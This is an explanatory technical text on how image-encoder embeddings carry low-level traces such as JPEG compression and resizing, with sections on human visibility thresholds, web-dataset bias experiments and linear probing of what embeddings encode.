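# Low-level image properties in learned embeddings and their use for detecting subtle input shifts

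## Image embeddings and the low-level properties of images

An image embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a neural network, called an image encoder, computes from a picture. The encoder is meant to give pictures of similar things embeddings that are close together. Software can search a photo library, or match a new scan against old ones, by comparing a few hundred numbers per picture instead of millions of pixels. Most users take an encoder that someone else has trained, freeze its weights and build on its output.

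An image embedding is meant to summarise what the picture shows, but it also carries traces of how the picture was captured and processed, such as the camera, compression and resizing. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, studied 47 encoders and could recover such traces from many of them, including traces that people can barely see.

### From pixels to a vector

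A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Many current encoders are vision transformers, which start by cutting the image into square patches. *SegDINO* (2025), a segmentation method built on Meta's encoder DINOv3, gives the number of patches as (H/p) × (W/p) for an image H pixels high and W wide with patches p pixels across. A 224 by 224 image cut into 16-pixel patches therefore has 14 × 14 = 196 of them. A linear projection, which is a set of weighted sums of the pixel values, turns each patch into a vector called a token. Further layers then update the tokens and pass information between them.

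One extra token belongs to no patch and comes to describe the whole picture. Some encoders output only that token, while the DINOv3 variant in *DINO Soars* (2026) concatenates it with the average of the patch tokens. Older convolutional networks such as ResNet slide small filters across the picture and average the responses over all positions. The final vector has 512 numbers in one common version of the encoder CLIP and 2,048 in the widely used ResNet-50. The first projection acts directly on the pixel values, and no step in the pipeline is designed to separate the scene from noise and compression errors.

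To compare two embeddings u and v, software usually computes their cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them and ignores their lengths:

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For example, if embeddings had only three numbers, a query photograph of a cat might have the embedding (2, 2, 1), a stored photograph of another cat (2, 1, 2), and one of a truck (−1, 2, 2). All three vectors have length 3. The query's similarity is (4 + 2 + 2)/9 = 0.89 to the other cat and (−2 + 4 + 2)/9 = 0.44 to the truck.

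Nearest-neighbour classification finds the k stored images most similar to the query and gives the query their majority label. With k = 1, the query above gets the label "cat". The method has no training step, so it can't learn to give less weight to an unhelpful coordinate. As a greatly exaggerated example, suppose that saving the stored cat image again at another compression setting changed the third number in its embedding from 2 to −2. Its similarity to the query would drop to 0.44, the same as the truck's. In real embeddings, such effects are spread thinly over hundreds of coordinates, but they still affect the similarity.

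### What training teaches an encoder to ignore

Encoders differ in their training task, and the task largely determines which changes to a picture should leave the embedding alone.

Supervised encoders learn from labelled photographs, typically from ImageNet, a large collection sorted by category. Training adjusts the weights until the last layer predicts the right label, and users then keep the vector that feeds into that layer. The encoder learns to ignore properties unrelated to the label only indirectly, because they do not help predict it. Many training recipes also add augmentations, random alterations to the training pictures, but the choice of augmentations varies between models.

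Contrastive vision-language encoders learn from captioned images. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. In each batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the N true matches and lowers that of the N² − N false ones, which number more than a billion per step at their batch size of 32,768. The only augmentation was a random square crop, so training encouraged tolerance to changes in framing but did not explicitly encourage tolerance to changes in colour, blur or compression.

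Self-supervised encoders do without labels and captions. In SimCLR, the method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced, the program makes two altered views of each picture by random cropping, colour distortion and Gaussian blur. For a pair of views i and j from the same picture, training minimises

−log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

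where the sum runs over every view in the batch except i itself, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss punishes near misses. The loss falls when the two views land close together and everything else lands further off. It therefore asks for invariance to exactly the alterations on the list. DINOv2, a later self-supervised encoder, uses colour jitter, blurring and greyscale conversion, according to Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*.

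In SimCLR, the z in the formula is the output of a small extra network, the projection head, which users throw away after training. The embedding comes from the stage before it. Chen and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the list of alterations used in training, then trained small classifiers to tell noisy pictures from clean ones. The classifier given the head's output was right 59.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, while the one given the embedding was right 99.5% of the time. The list of alterations is therefore a poor guide to what information the embedding has lost.

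He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, trained masked autoencoders (MAE) by hiding about 75% of each image and having the network fill in the missing pixels from the rest. The encoder has to cope with missing parts, but because the target is the pixels themselves, ignoring brightness or colour would make the reconstruction worse.

Image encoders are still trained both on captions and by self-supervision. The strongest public encoders that *DINOv3* (2025) compares with Meta's own include SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, which learn from captions, and DINOv2, which is self-supervised.

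### Content, processing and capture

Semantic content is what an image shows, such as objects, scenes, a species or a diagnosis. A low-level property is a property of the pixels that can change while the content stays the same. Capture and later processing both leave low-level traces in an image. Acquisition traces depend on the camera or scanner, the exposure time, the aperture, the sensor's sensitivity setting (ISO) and the focal length. Processing traces come from steps such as compression, sharpening or resizing.

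A researcher can compress an existing photograph in six ways and compare the results with the scene held constant, but cannot retake it with another lens. Studies of acquisition traces therefore have to rely on Exif tags, the settings that cameras write into the image file, or on pairs of photographs of the same scene. Ramos and colleagues used both, and took 730 such pairs themselves. The encoder never receives the tags, so any information about the camera in its embedding comes from the pixels.

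### How JPEG changes the pixels and spares the picture

JPEG compression is the clearest example of a process that greatly changes an image's statistics while barely changing how it looks. An expert group formed in 1986 developed the standard, which CCITT published in 1992 as *Digital Compression and Coding of Continuous-tone Still images*.

1. The program converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels.
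2. It may then shrink the colour channels, because people see fine detail in colour less well than in brightness. This is chroma subsampling. The setting 4:2:0 halves both colour channels in width and height and so keeps a quarter of their values; 4:4:4 keeps them all.
3. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels.
4. A frequency transform, the discrete cosine transform, rewrites each block's 64 pixel values as 64 coefficients. The first gives the block's average level. The others give the strength of wave patterns from coarse to fine. Up to this point the block is still recoverable, apart from tiny rounding errors.
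5. The program divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds to the nearest whole number. This is quantisation, and the rounding is permanent.
6. Lossless coding packs the whole numbers into a file. To display the picture, a decoder multiplies them by the step sizes again and reverses the transform.

The quality factor sets the step sizes. It is not a percentage of anything. In the file Lane (1998), in *jcparam.c*, wrote for a widely used JPEG library, a quality Q of 50 or more multiplies the standard's sample table of step sizes by (200 − 2Q)/100, with rounding. The library's defaults are quality 75 and half-size colour channels. For the brightness channel the rule gives these steps:

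| Coefficient | Quality 95 | Quality 85 | Quality 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block average | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| A middle frequency (fourth row, fourth column) | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| Finest diagonal pattern | 10 | 30 | 50 |

Suppose the finest pattern in some block has strength 23. At quality 95 the program stores 23/10, rounded to 2, and the decoder restores 20. At quality 75 it stores 23/50, rounded to 0, and the pattern is lost. This loss makes the two versions differ by at most 5 grey levels out of 255 at any pixel, in a ripple one or two pixels wide that few people would spot in a photograph.

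Across the whole picture, though, the values of that coefficient cluster on multiples of 10 at quality 95 and multiples of 50 at quality 75, and in most blocks of an ordinary photograph the value is zero. Faint seams also appear where neighbouring blocks meet. *Image Rotation Angle Estimation* (2026) notes that analysts can detect the 8-by-8 grid and estimate the step sizes from the decoded pixels alone. Networks can use the grid too. In one of the paper's tests, the experimenters blurred away a photograph's grid, added a new one at 20° to the content and used trained models to estimate how far the picture had turned. The rough orientation in the models' estimates came from the content, and the exact angle came from the grid.

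Sensor noise, blur and sharpening also change an image's low-level properties. Sensor noise adds small random errors at each pixel and becomes more prominent when a photographer raises the ISO setting in dim light. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, which weakens fine patterns and leaves coarse ones. Sharpening strengthens fine patterns. Ramos and colleagues sharpened a picture by adding α times the picture to (1 − α) times a blurred copy, so with α = 2, a pixel of value 100 whose blurred value is 90 becomes 110.

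Resizing averages neighbouring pixels in a fixed pattern (interpolation) to fill in values at positions where the original had none. This makes some pixels, at regular intervals, predictable from their neighbours. The choice of averaging rule also leaves a fainter mark. A photograph from the web has usually gone through several of these operations before a researcher adds another, and most encoders resize and crop it again before processing it.

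### Subtle changes, corruptions and attacks

Most research on the robustness of vision models has dealt with severe corruptions, such as heavy noise, strong blur, and compression harsh enough to produce visible blocks. These destroy part of the evidence for what the picture contains, and people may struggle with them too. A subtle change leaves that evidence intact. The same operation can produce both kinds of change. JPEG compression, for example, is subtle at quality 95 and a corruption at quality 5, with no natural boundary between the two. A subtle change can also be easy to see. For *Substance or Style*, Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues (2023) picked 30 alterations that they expected trained people to recognise without error, and many of these, such as a shift in hue, leave the objects clear.

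Ramos and colleagues add a point that seems to me… 

more basic: corruption benchmarks start from a supposedly clean picture and damage it, whereas in practice there is no clean picture. Every photograph has some camera and some compression behind it, and quality 75 is as legitimate a state as quality 95.

An adversarial perturbation can be as faint as any compression trace, or fainter, but it differs in origin. An attacker searches for a pattern of pixel changes that pushes a particular model into error, whereas a phone that saves a photograph at quality 75 does so without reference to any model. A random pattern of the same size as the attacker's would normally have no effect. In work that Ramos and colleagues review, altering one pixel was enough to change a model's prediction. An adversarial pattern sometimes also fools models other than the one it was designed for.

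These distinctions are harder to apply to some real pictures. Film grain is an acquisition trace if it arises at capture and a processing trace if an editor adds it later in software, though the two may look identical. Fine grain in a small print is subtle, while coarse grain in a big enlargement is obvious. Even then, "corruption" is the wrong word for it, because faces remain easy to recognise.

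A scanner's contrast curve, the rule by which it converts measured light into grey levels, is harder to classify. Raising relative brightness to the power 1.1 moves a mid-grey pixel from 128 to 119. That is nearly twice the largest change in the JPEG example, and it affects almost every pixel, but no edge moves and a viewer without the original would probably not notice. The curve is a low-level property when the task is recognising a fracture, but changing it changes the content for a program that estimates bone density from brightness, because the diagnosis depends on that brightness.

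Style transfer, such as using software to make a photograph look like an oil painting, is not a subtle shift, because anyone can see the change. Rashtchian and colleagues class it as a non-semantic alteration, which is reasonable if the label is "dog" but less so if the label is a breed that people identify by its coat, since style transfer replaces the texture of the fur. In a catalogue of paintings, the style may itself be the label.

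## Why people miss small changes in images

### The just noticeable difference

People notice a faint change in an image, such as compression in a photograph, on some viewings and miss it on others. Experimenters therefore repeat the comparison at several strengths of the change and plot how often people detect it at each strength. This psychometric curve rises smoothly from near 0% to near 100%, and the just noticeable difference (JND) is the strength at which it passes 50%.

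Answers to the question "do you see a difference?" also depend on how ready a person is to say yes. A forced-choice test avoids this by making the viewer choose which of two pictures was altered. A viewer who only guesses scores 50% on average. One who detects the change half the time and guesses otherwise scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%, so 75% correct marks the JND.

A just noticeable difference (JND) holds only for the conditions under which it was measured. Mohammadi, Jenadeleh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression*, list display size, viewing distance, room lighting and how the images are presented among the factors that affect it, and ask researchers to report these with every value. Zhu, Amirpour and colleagues (2026), in *Is there a relationship between Mean Opinion Score and Just Noticeable Difference?*, had 20 people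 rate video clips at home. Members of the same household had similar biases in their ratings, while people with the same television model in different homes did not. The room may therefore matter more than the screen, although the similarity within households could also come from couples having similar habits.

### Brightness, fine detail and clutter

Weber's law, a nineteenth-century finding, holds that the smallest visible change in brightness, ΔI, is a fixed fraction k of the starting brightness I, so ΔI = kI. If k is 2%, a patch of brightness 100 must change by 2 for people to notice, and a patch of brightness 200 must change by 4. The same change in light intensity is therefore easier to see in dark areas. Image files compensate for much of this by storing brightness on a curved scale that assigns more of its 256 levels to dark tones. The law fails in very dim light.

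The fineness of a change matters at least as much. Vision scientists test it with gratings, which are patterns of light and dark stripes. A grating's spatial frequency is the number of cycles, each made up of one light and one dark stripe, per degree of visual angle. *A Perceptual Model for Eccentricity-dependent Spatio-temporal Flicker Fusion* (2021) defines the contrast sensitivity function as the inverse of the smallest detectable contrast at each frequency. For people, it peaks at around 4–6 cycles per degree, according to *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), and declines above that.

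Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, used a display on a slide to find where the decline ends, and put the limit as high as 94 pixels per degree. The preprint of the study, *Resolution limit of the eye* (2024), models the decline as

log S = log S₀ + k(1 + kₑe)ρ

where S is the sensitivity, ρ the spatial frequency, e the angle from the centre of gaze, and k a negative constant. Each extra cycle per degree thus divides sensitivity by the same factor, and the factor grows towards the edge of the visual field.

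A 65-inch screen 3,840 pixels wide has about 93 pixels per degree when seen from 2 metres. At that distance, stripes one pixel wide have a frequency of 47 cycles per degree, roughly ten times the frequency that people see best, and a viewer would barely make them out even at full contrast. The ripple that JPEG compression removed in the earlier example had less than a tenth of full contrast. From 1 metre, the same stripes have a frequency of 23 cycles per degree and are easier to see.

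An encoder gets the same pixel values at any viewing distance. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* estimated contrast sensitivity curves for AI models that take both images and text. Some models' curves had no clear peak, and some models were more sensitive than people at high spatial frequencies.

Clutter also hides changes. In *The spatial area of the normalization pool in early visual processing*, observers needed more contrast to detect a target on a background pattern (a mask) of 40% contrast than on one of 15%. The usual explanation is that the visual system divides its response to a pattern by the activity of neighbouring cells that respond to similar patterns. In a simple version, the response is c/(σ + m), where c is the strength of the pattern, m is the neighbouring activity and σ is a constant. For example, if σ = 1, a compression error of strength 2 produces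 a response of 2 in a blank sky (m = 0) but 0.2 in foliage (m = 9).

A mask has to resemble a change to hide it well. *Line drawings as a tool to probe edge sensitivity in natural scenes* reports that noise hid edges best when the two had similar spatial frequencies. Fine grain therefore hides fine compression errors well but does little to hide a slow drift in colour.

Sources disagree about whether edges hide errors. Textbook accounts often say they do, as texture does, but Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2026), in *JPEG AIC2026*, list edges with text, faces and smooth areas as places where compression errors stay noticeable. Quality metrics, the formulas that predict how visible a distortion is, also treat edges differently. Of those that Mohammadi and colleagues review, IW-SSIM gives less weight to regions rich in texture and edges, while FLIP gives edges extra weight. Both views may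 be right, but for different edges. Errors are hard to see on a twig among other twigs, while any ringing along a roofline stands out against the smooth sky.

### Comparing two pictures and judging one

A viewer comparing two pictures side by side has to look from one to the other and remember the first. A flicker test removes this need by alternating the two versions several times a second in the same place, so that any difference appears as flicker. In a pilot study reported in *Large-scale crowdsourced subjective assessment of picturewise just noticeable difference* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2022), the flicker test was about twice as sensitive as side-by-side viewing.

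Judging one picture alone is harder still, because the viewer can only compare it with a general idea of how such things look. Square blocks in a sky are easy to spot because skies don't contain squares, but slight blur or a small change of contrast could just as easily belong to the original scene. People see nearly all photographs without an original for comparison, so a change well above one JND in a flicker test can pass unnoticed in ordinary use. No published JND directly measures how large a change must be before someone without the original would notice it.

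Even the wording of the task changes the threshold. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Localization of Just Noticeable Difference for Image Compression*, repeated the flicker test on 300 images from the 2022 study but asked people to find flicker in at least three places. Most thresholds rose, meaning that the images had to be compressed more before people could do the task. According to the line fitted to the JPEG results, an image with an average threshold at quality 71 in the first study would have one at about quality 52 in the second. The order of the images changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.83, so images that hid compression well in one study tended to do so in the other.

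### How many JPEG qualities people can tell apart

The best-known measurement of JPEG thresholds is MCL-JCI, which Jin, Lin and colleagues (2015) describe in *Statistical Study on Perceived JPEG Image Quality via MCL-JCI Dataset Construction*. They saved 50 source images of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels at all 100 quality factors. More than 150 volunteers aged 20 to 40 took part, only ten of them experts, and 30 people judged each image. The volunteers sat 2 metres from a 65-inch television, compared two versions side by side and said whether they noticed a difference.

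Comparing every pair would have taken too long, so the experimenters used a binary search. Each viewer first compared the anchor, the version at quality 100, with the worst version. If the viewer could tell them apart, the next comparison was between the anchor and a version at about quality 50. A viewer who saw a difference then compared the anchor with a version at about 75, and one who saw none compared it with a version at about 25. After about seven comparisons, the search found the highest quality that looked different from the anchor. That version was the first JND point and became the anchor in the search for the second, and so on down the scale.

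Most images had between four and seven JND points, which divide the 100 quality factors into five to eight levels that people can tell apart. Images with large smooth backgrounds tended to have more levels. In one example, the loss of quality was easier to see in the sky than in the trees. A picture full of people had few levels because the crowd acted as random texture. Content also affected the number of levels, with a face in the foreground producing more than a cup in the background.

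Observers also differed. *A GMM-Based Stair Quality Model for Human Perceived JPEG Images* (Hu, Wang and Kuo, 2015) notes that people who found a JND point at high quality tended to find more points overall. Because observers differ, *SUR-FeatNet* (Lin, Hosu and colleagues, 2020) treats an image's JND as a random variable across the population. It uses the satisfied user ratio, SUR(x) = P(JND > x), the share of people who still see no difference at distortion level x. A company that wants 75% of its customers to notice nothing can use this curve to find how much it can compress an image.

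The evidence is too weak for Jin and colleagues' conclusion that perceived quality falls in steps, staying flat between just-noticeable-difference (JND) points and dropping at each one. In their procedure, viewers answer yes-or-no questions and the anchor resets after every yes, which produces steps whatever the shape of the underlying curve. The number of steps also depends on how the analyst merges the viewers' answers. For one image, an older method gave five steps and the method of Hu and colleagues gave seven.

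### Changes smaller than one JND

Engineers working on high-fidelity compression need to rank compressed pictures that all look perfect at a glance. JPEG AIC-3, a recent standard for such tests, boosts the visibility of the differences and then corrects for the boost. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, experimenters enlarge each picture twofold, double its pixel differences from the original and alternate it with the original at 10 Hz. Viewers choose which of two compressed pictures flickers more, or answer "not sure". Other viewers compare the pictures without the boost, and a fitted curve, t = γ₁d + γ₂d², relates the boosted distortion t to the ordinary distortion d.

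The resulting scale can express differences smaller than one just-noticeable difference (JND). It is based on a model in which each picture's perceived quality varies randomly from one look to the next, and one JND is the gap at which viewers choose correctly 75% of the time. Under this model, a gap of 4 JND gives 99.7% correct choices and a gap of 0.2 JND gives about 55%. A change of 0.2 JND therefore raises correct choices about 5 percentage points above chance, but no single viewer would notice that effect.

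Researchers have since applied the method to newer formats. *Subjective Visual Quality Assessment for High-Fidelity Learning-Based Image Compression* (2025) reports a study in which 459 online participants judged images compressed with JPEG AI, a codec built on neural networks. *Fine-Grained HDR Image Quality Assessment From Noticeably Distorted to Very High Fidelity* (2025) covers 100 compressed high-dynamic-range images.

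The largest collection at this scale has no human scores yet. Jenadeleh and colleagues compressed 70 source images with conventional and neural codecs to make 9,618 versions, at intervals of 0.2 just noticeable differences (JND) from 0.2 to 4.0. They set the intervals with a quality metric, so the JND labels are still predictions. When they ran 36 metrics on the images, the results agreed less as the intervals shrank, especially for neural codecs.

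### Telling three web collections apart

*A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) asked people and a neural network to say which of three large web collections (YFCC, CC and DataComp) an image came from. Twenty researchers with a background in machine learning labelled 100 images each, with unlimited time and labelled examples to browse throughout. Their average accuracy was 45.4%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and only two passed 50%. The 14 with experience in computer vision did no better than the rest. A network trained on a million images from each collection scored 84.7% on new images.

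Practice explains some of the gap. With 10,000 training images per collection and no augmentation, the network scored 43.2%, slightly below the researchers. But the task requires neither a large network nor a purpose-built encoder. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4% after full training, and a linear classifier reached 76.2% using frozen embeddings from an MAE encoder that had not been trained on any of the three collections.

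Liu and He suspected low-level traces such as JPEG settings. To test this they damaged all the images, for training and testing alike, and trained the network again:

| Damage to every image | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.7% |
| Strong colour changes | 80.2% |
| Strong noise | 75.1% |
| Strong blur | 78.1% |
| Reduction to 64 × 64 pixels | 78.4% |
| Reduction to 32 × 32 pixels | 68.4% |

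Faint compression traces should not survive most of this, so Liu and He concluded that the network also used something beyond them.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that the check missed a more robust trace. The collections differ in the original sizes of their images, and resizing every image to 224 by 224 pixels leaves marks that depend on the original size. They gave trained networks 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp. Each network labelled between 746 and 831 of them as DataComp. Shrinking real images to 112 pixels and enlarging them again, which disturbs the marks, cut accuracy from 84–87% to 68–72%. Networks that saw only the residue of resizing, which is the difference between an image and a copy shrunk and enlarged again, scored 88–89%.

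The texture experiment is good evidence that networks use image size. The other two experiments are harder to interpret, because shrinking an image also destroys fine content and the residue still contains the outlines of objects. Even after the double resizing, accuracy was about twice chance.

*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) also provides direct evidence that the collections differ in content. Classifiers could identify an image's collection from its caption, which contains no pixels. Redrawing each image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a code and rebuilds it, lowered accuracy only from 82.0% to 77.4%. That step probably removes JPEG traces, though the softness of an enlarged thumbnail may survive it. Both content and traces help distinguish the collections, but none of these experiments shows how much of the 39-point gap between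 people and the network comes from each.

### Below threshold, unattended, or visible only on average

The researchers in the user study could have missed useful differences for several reasons. The regular pixel pattern that resizing leaves is probably too faint to see on an ordinary screen, however closely someone looks, though magnification might reveal it. The softness of an enlarged thumbnail is visible, but someone who is wondering whether the picture is an advertisement may not notice it, and a hint about what to look for would help. If one collection has somewhat more products on white backgrounds than another, a person would have to count them across many images to notice the difference.

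Forced-choice tests show that people often take in more than they report. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025), Nartker, Firestone and colleagues had people judge which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared off to one side, and 28.6% of people said they hadn't noticed anything unusual. The experimenters then told participants that there had been a line and made them choose whether it was on the left or right. Of those who had said they noticed nothing, 63.6% chose correctly, against 50% for guessing. If each of them had either seen the line or guessed, about 27% must have seen it.

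In later experiments, some people were shown no extra line but were still asked whether they had noticed anything. In one of these experiments, about 7% of them said they had, compared with 71% of those who were shown a line. Nartker and colleagues calculate from these rates that people were biased toward saying no. Even those who were confident that they had seen nothing did better than chance as a group.

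The line was large and plainly visible to anyone who looked for it, so the result concerns people's attention and their caution in reporting what they saw. We can't apply it to compression traces near the threshold of visibility, but it gives a reason to distrust "nobody noticed anything" as evidence that a change was invisible.

Research on adversarial perturbations tests changes closer to the threshold of detection, with mixed results. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that these perturbations affect people's judgements as well as networks'. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement between people and networks about such images fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled the choice of images and answers. Both results can hold if a perturbation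 shifts people's choices without making the image look to them like the class the network assigns.

The video study by Zhu and colleagues shows that a difference can appear in the average across clips but go undetected in individual clips. They used clips at the compression level where 75% of viewers in an earlier test had seen no difference from the reference. If those viewers rate a clip 5 out of 5 and the rest rate it 4, the mean should be 4.75. The actual mean was 4.79, with the reference set at 5. But when each clip was considered separately, ratings from 20 people distinguished the compressed version from the reference in only 10.71% of cases. The clips were chosen so that a quarter of viewers could see the difference, but 20 ratings of one clip were usually too few to prove it.

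## What it means for an embedding to encode a property

Networks told the three web collections apart partly by traces that people miss. Researchers often describe such a finding by saying that an embedding "encodes" a property, but the word can stand for any of four claims:

1. Some function, however complicated, recovers the property from the vector.
2. A weighted sum of the vector's coordinates recovers it.
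3. The property affects distances between vectors enough to change which images count as similar.
4. The decisions of a model built on the vectors depend on the property.

An engineer can use either of the first two to detect a change of camera. Someone worried about bad search results needs evidence about distances, and someone worried about wrong diagnoses needs evidence about decisions.

### Four claims in two dimensions

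Suppose an encoder outputs only two numbers per image, and the images show cats or trucks, saved at JPEG quality 95 or 75. Here are three imaginary encoders:

| Encoder | Cat, quality 95 | Cat, quality 75 | Truck, quality 95 | Truck, quality 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangled | (0, 0) | (0, 10) | (10, 10) | (10, 0) |
| Faint | (0, 0) | (0, 0.1) | (10, 0) | (10, 0.1) |
| Strong | (0, 0) | (0, 20) | (10, 0) | (10, 20) |

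With the tangled encoder, the two numbers are equal at quality 95 and different at quality 75, so checking whether they are equal always recovers the quality. No weighted sum of the two numbers can do this, because classifying by a weighted sum means drawing a straight line across the plane, and every straight line leaves at least one of the four groups on the wrong side.

With the faint encoder, a linear function can recover the compression quality perfectly from the second number. But the embeddings of two cat images are never more than 0.1 apart, while those of a cat and a truck are at least 10 apart. The nearest neighbour of a cat image is therefore always another cat image, whatever the compression.

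With the strong encoder, a cat at quality 95 is 20 away from a cat at quality 75 and 10 away from a truck at quality 95. If all the stored cats have quality 75 and all the stored trucks have quality 95, a nearest-neighbour classifier labels the quality-95 cat a truck. A classifier that labels an image a truck whenever the first number exceeds 5 still makes no mistakes, because it ignores the second number.

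In *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, Su and Zhang (2026) prove with a similar pair of coordinates that a probe can recover a property that a classifier doesn't use. By their definition, a classifier uses a property if changing that property's value changes the distribution of the classifier's outputs. Use is therefore a fact about the classifier, and the same frozen encoder can feed one classifier that depends on JPEG quality and another that doesn't.

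The later claims don't imply the earlier ones either. For example, if a classifier checks whether the tangled encoder's two numbers are equal, its output depends entirely on JPEG quality, even though no linear probe can recover JPEG quality from those numbers.

The claim that some function can recover a property from an embedding is weaker than it sounds. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2020) makes this point about BERT, a language model. Two different sentences almost never get identical vectors, so in principle a function could turn the vectors back into the sentences, and the vectors contain all the information in the text. The same is true of any photo collection in which no two files share an embedding. A table listing each embedding next to its JPEG quality would recover every quality in the collection but be useless for a new photograph.

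*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with the sender's plans even though an opponent without the key can't extract it. The paper proposes counting only the information that a chosen family of predictors can extract, which it calls usable information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that an embedding that encodes a property in a highly nonlinear form then has high total information about the property but low usable information.

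Linear predictors are the usual choice for testing whether an embedding encodes a property. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018), which concerns brain recordings, calls linearly decodable information "explicit" because a single downstream neuron could read it out. The same argument applies to artificial networks, whose layers also begin with weighted sums.

### Invariance and equivariance

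An embedding is invariant to a change in the picture if the change leaves the vector as it was. Equivariance is a looser condition, under which the vector may change, but in a regular way. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, write it as

φ(gx) ≈ M φ(x) for every image x

where φ is the encoder, g is the change to the picture and M is a map that must be the same for all images. Invariance is the special case in which M does nothing. Lenc and Vedaldi also want M to be simple, for example linear, because an encoder that loses no information always has some map of this kind, however contorted.

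In the toy example, compression to quality 75 adds 20 to the strong encoder's second number and replaces the tangled encoder's second number, b, with 10 − b. Both encoders are equivariant with a simple map, but a linear probe for quality works only on the strong one. Rashtchian and colleagues treat predicting transformations as a direct measure of equivariance, which seems too strong. A successful probe shows that altered and unaltered pictures get distinguishable vectors, but this can happen even when no single rule maps each unaltered picture's vector to the vector of its altered version.

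Stricter definitions cover only reversible changes, such as rotation by 90°. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) show in *Measuring Learned Equivariance* that if an embedding is exactly equivariant, the vectors of the original and rotated images must determine each other. Testing for this can rule out equivariance but not prove it. JPEG compression permanently discards detail, so only the looser definition applies to it.

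If an embedding were exactly invariant to a property, all four claims would be false, because nothing computed from the vector could depend on that property. A failed probe is weaker evidence against them. Su and Zhang note that a probe can fail because the vector lacks the information, the probe is too weak, or the sample is too small. In their audit of a drone benchmark, the test could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or more, so the observed correlation of 0.08 was no evidence that the information was missing.

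### How a probing experiment works

Ramos and colleagues tested for traces of JPEG compression roughly as follows:

1. They froze the encoder.
2. They gave each training image one of six compression settings at random, with equal probability, and compressed it accordingly.
3. They ran the images through the encoder and recorded each vector z with its setting.
4. They trained a linear probe on these records. For each setting k, the probe computes a score, wₖ · z + bₖ, and predicts the setting with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights wₖ and the constants bₖ. A fifth of the training images served to choose the learning rate and a penalty on large weights.
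5. They compressed separate test images at each of the six settings in turn and counted the probe's correct answers.
6. They averaged the accuracy over the settings and over ten random assignments, and compared it with chance, which is one in six or 16.7%.

Guessing on 50,000 test images would rarely give an accuracy more than half a percentage point from 16.7%, so even a small excess is unlikely to be luck. The photographs had also been compressed earlier, so the probe has to identify the last processing step when the previous ones are partly unknown.

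Freezing the encoder matters because its input pixels contain the trace. If training could also change the encoder's weights, the encoder could learn to pass on a trace that it used to discard. High accuracy would then not show whether the original embeddings contained the trace.

The probe, for its part, receives only the vector. If an encoder gives the same vector to a picture at quality 95 and at quality 75, any probe must give both versions the same answer, and it will be wrong about one of them. The general rule is the data-processing inequality, which Pimentel and colleagues write as

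I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R))

where I is mutual information, T is the property, R is the vector and c is any function of the vector. Further processing can make information easier to read or lose it, but can't restore what is gone.

If a decoder can recover a property from an embedding more accurately than chance, the embedding contains information about that property. To test whether training made the encoder keep that information, researchers need to compare the result with one from an untrained encoder. In one experiment in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), a decoder recovered an easy feature about 75% of the time from a network with random weights, compared with 50% for guessing.

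### From a successful probe to a property in use

The argument that a model uses a property because a probe can predict it needs four premises:

- The probe beats chance on new images.
- It does so because of what is in the vector, and not because of its own capacity to learn.
- The probe detects the property itself, and not some content that tends to accompany it.
- The model's decisions depend on the same information.

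Testing on held-out images establishes the first premise. The rest need separate evidence.

### When the probe does the work

A large enough probe can learn almost any set of labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes that predicted each word's part of speech from the embeddings of ELMo, a language model. For comparison, they built a control task that assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

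| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the meaningless one. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of how ELMo represents grammar.

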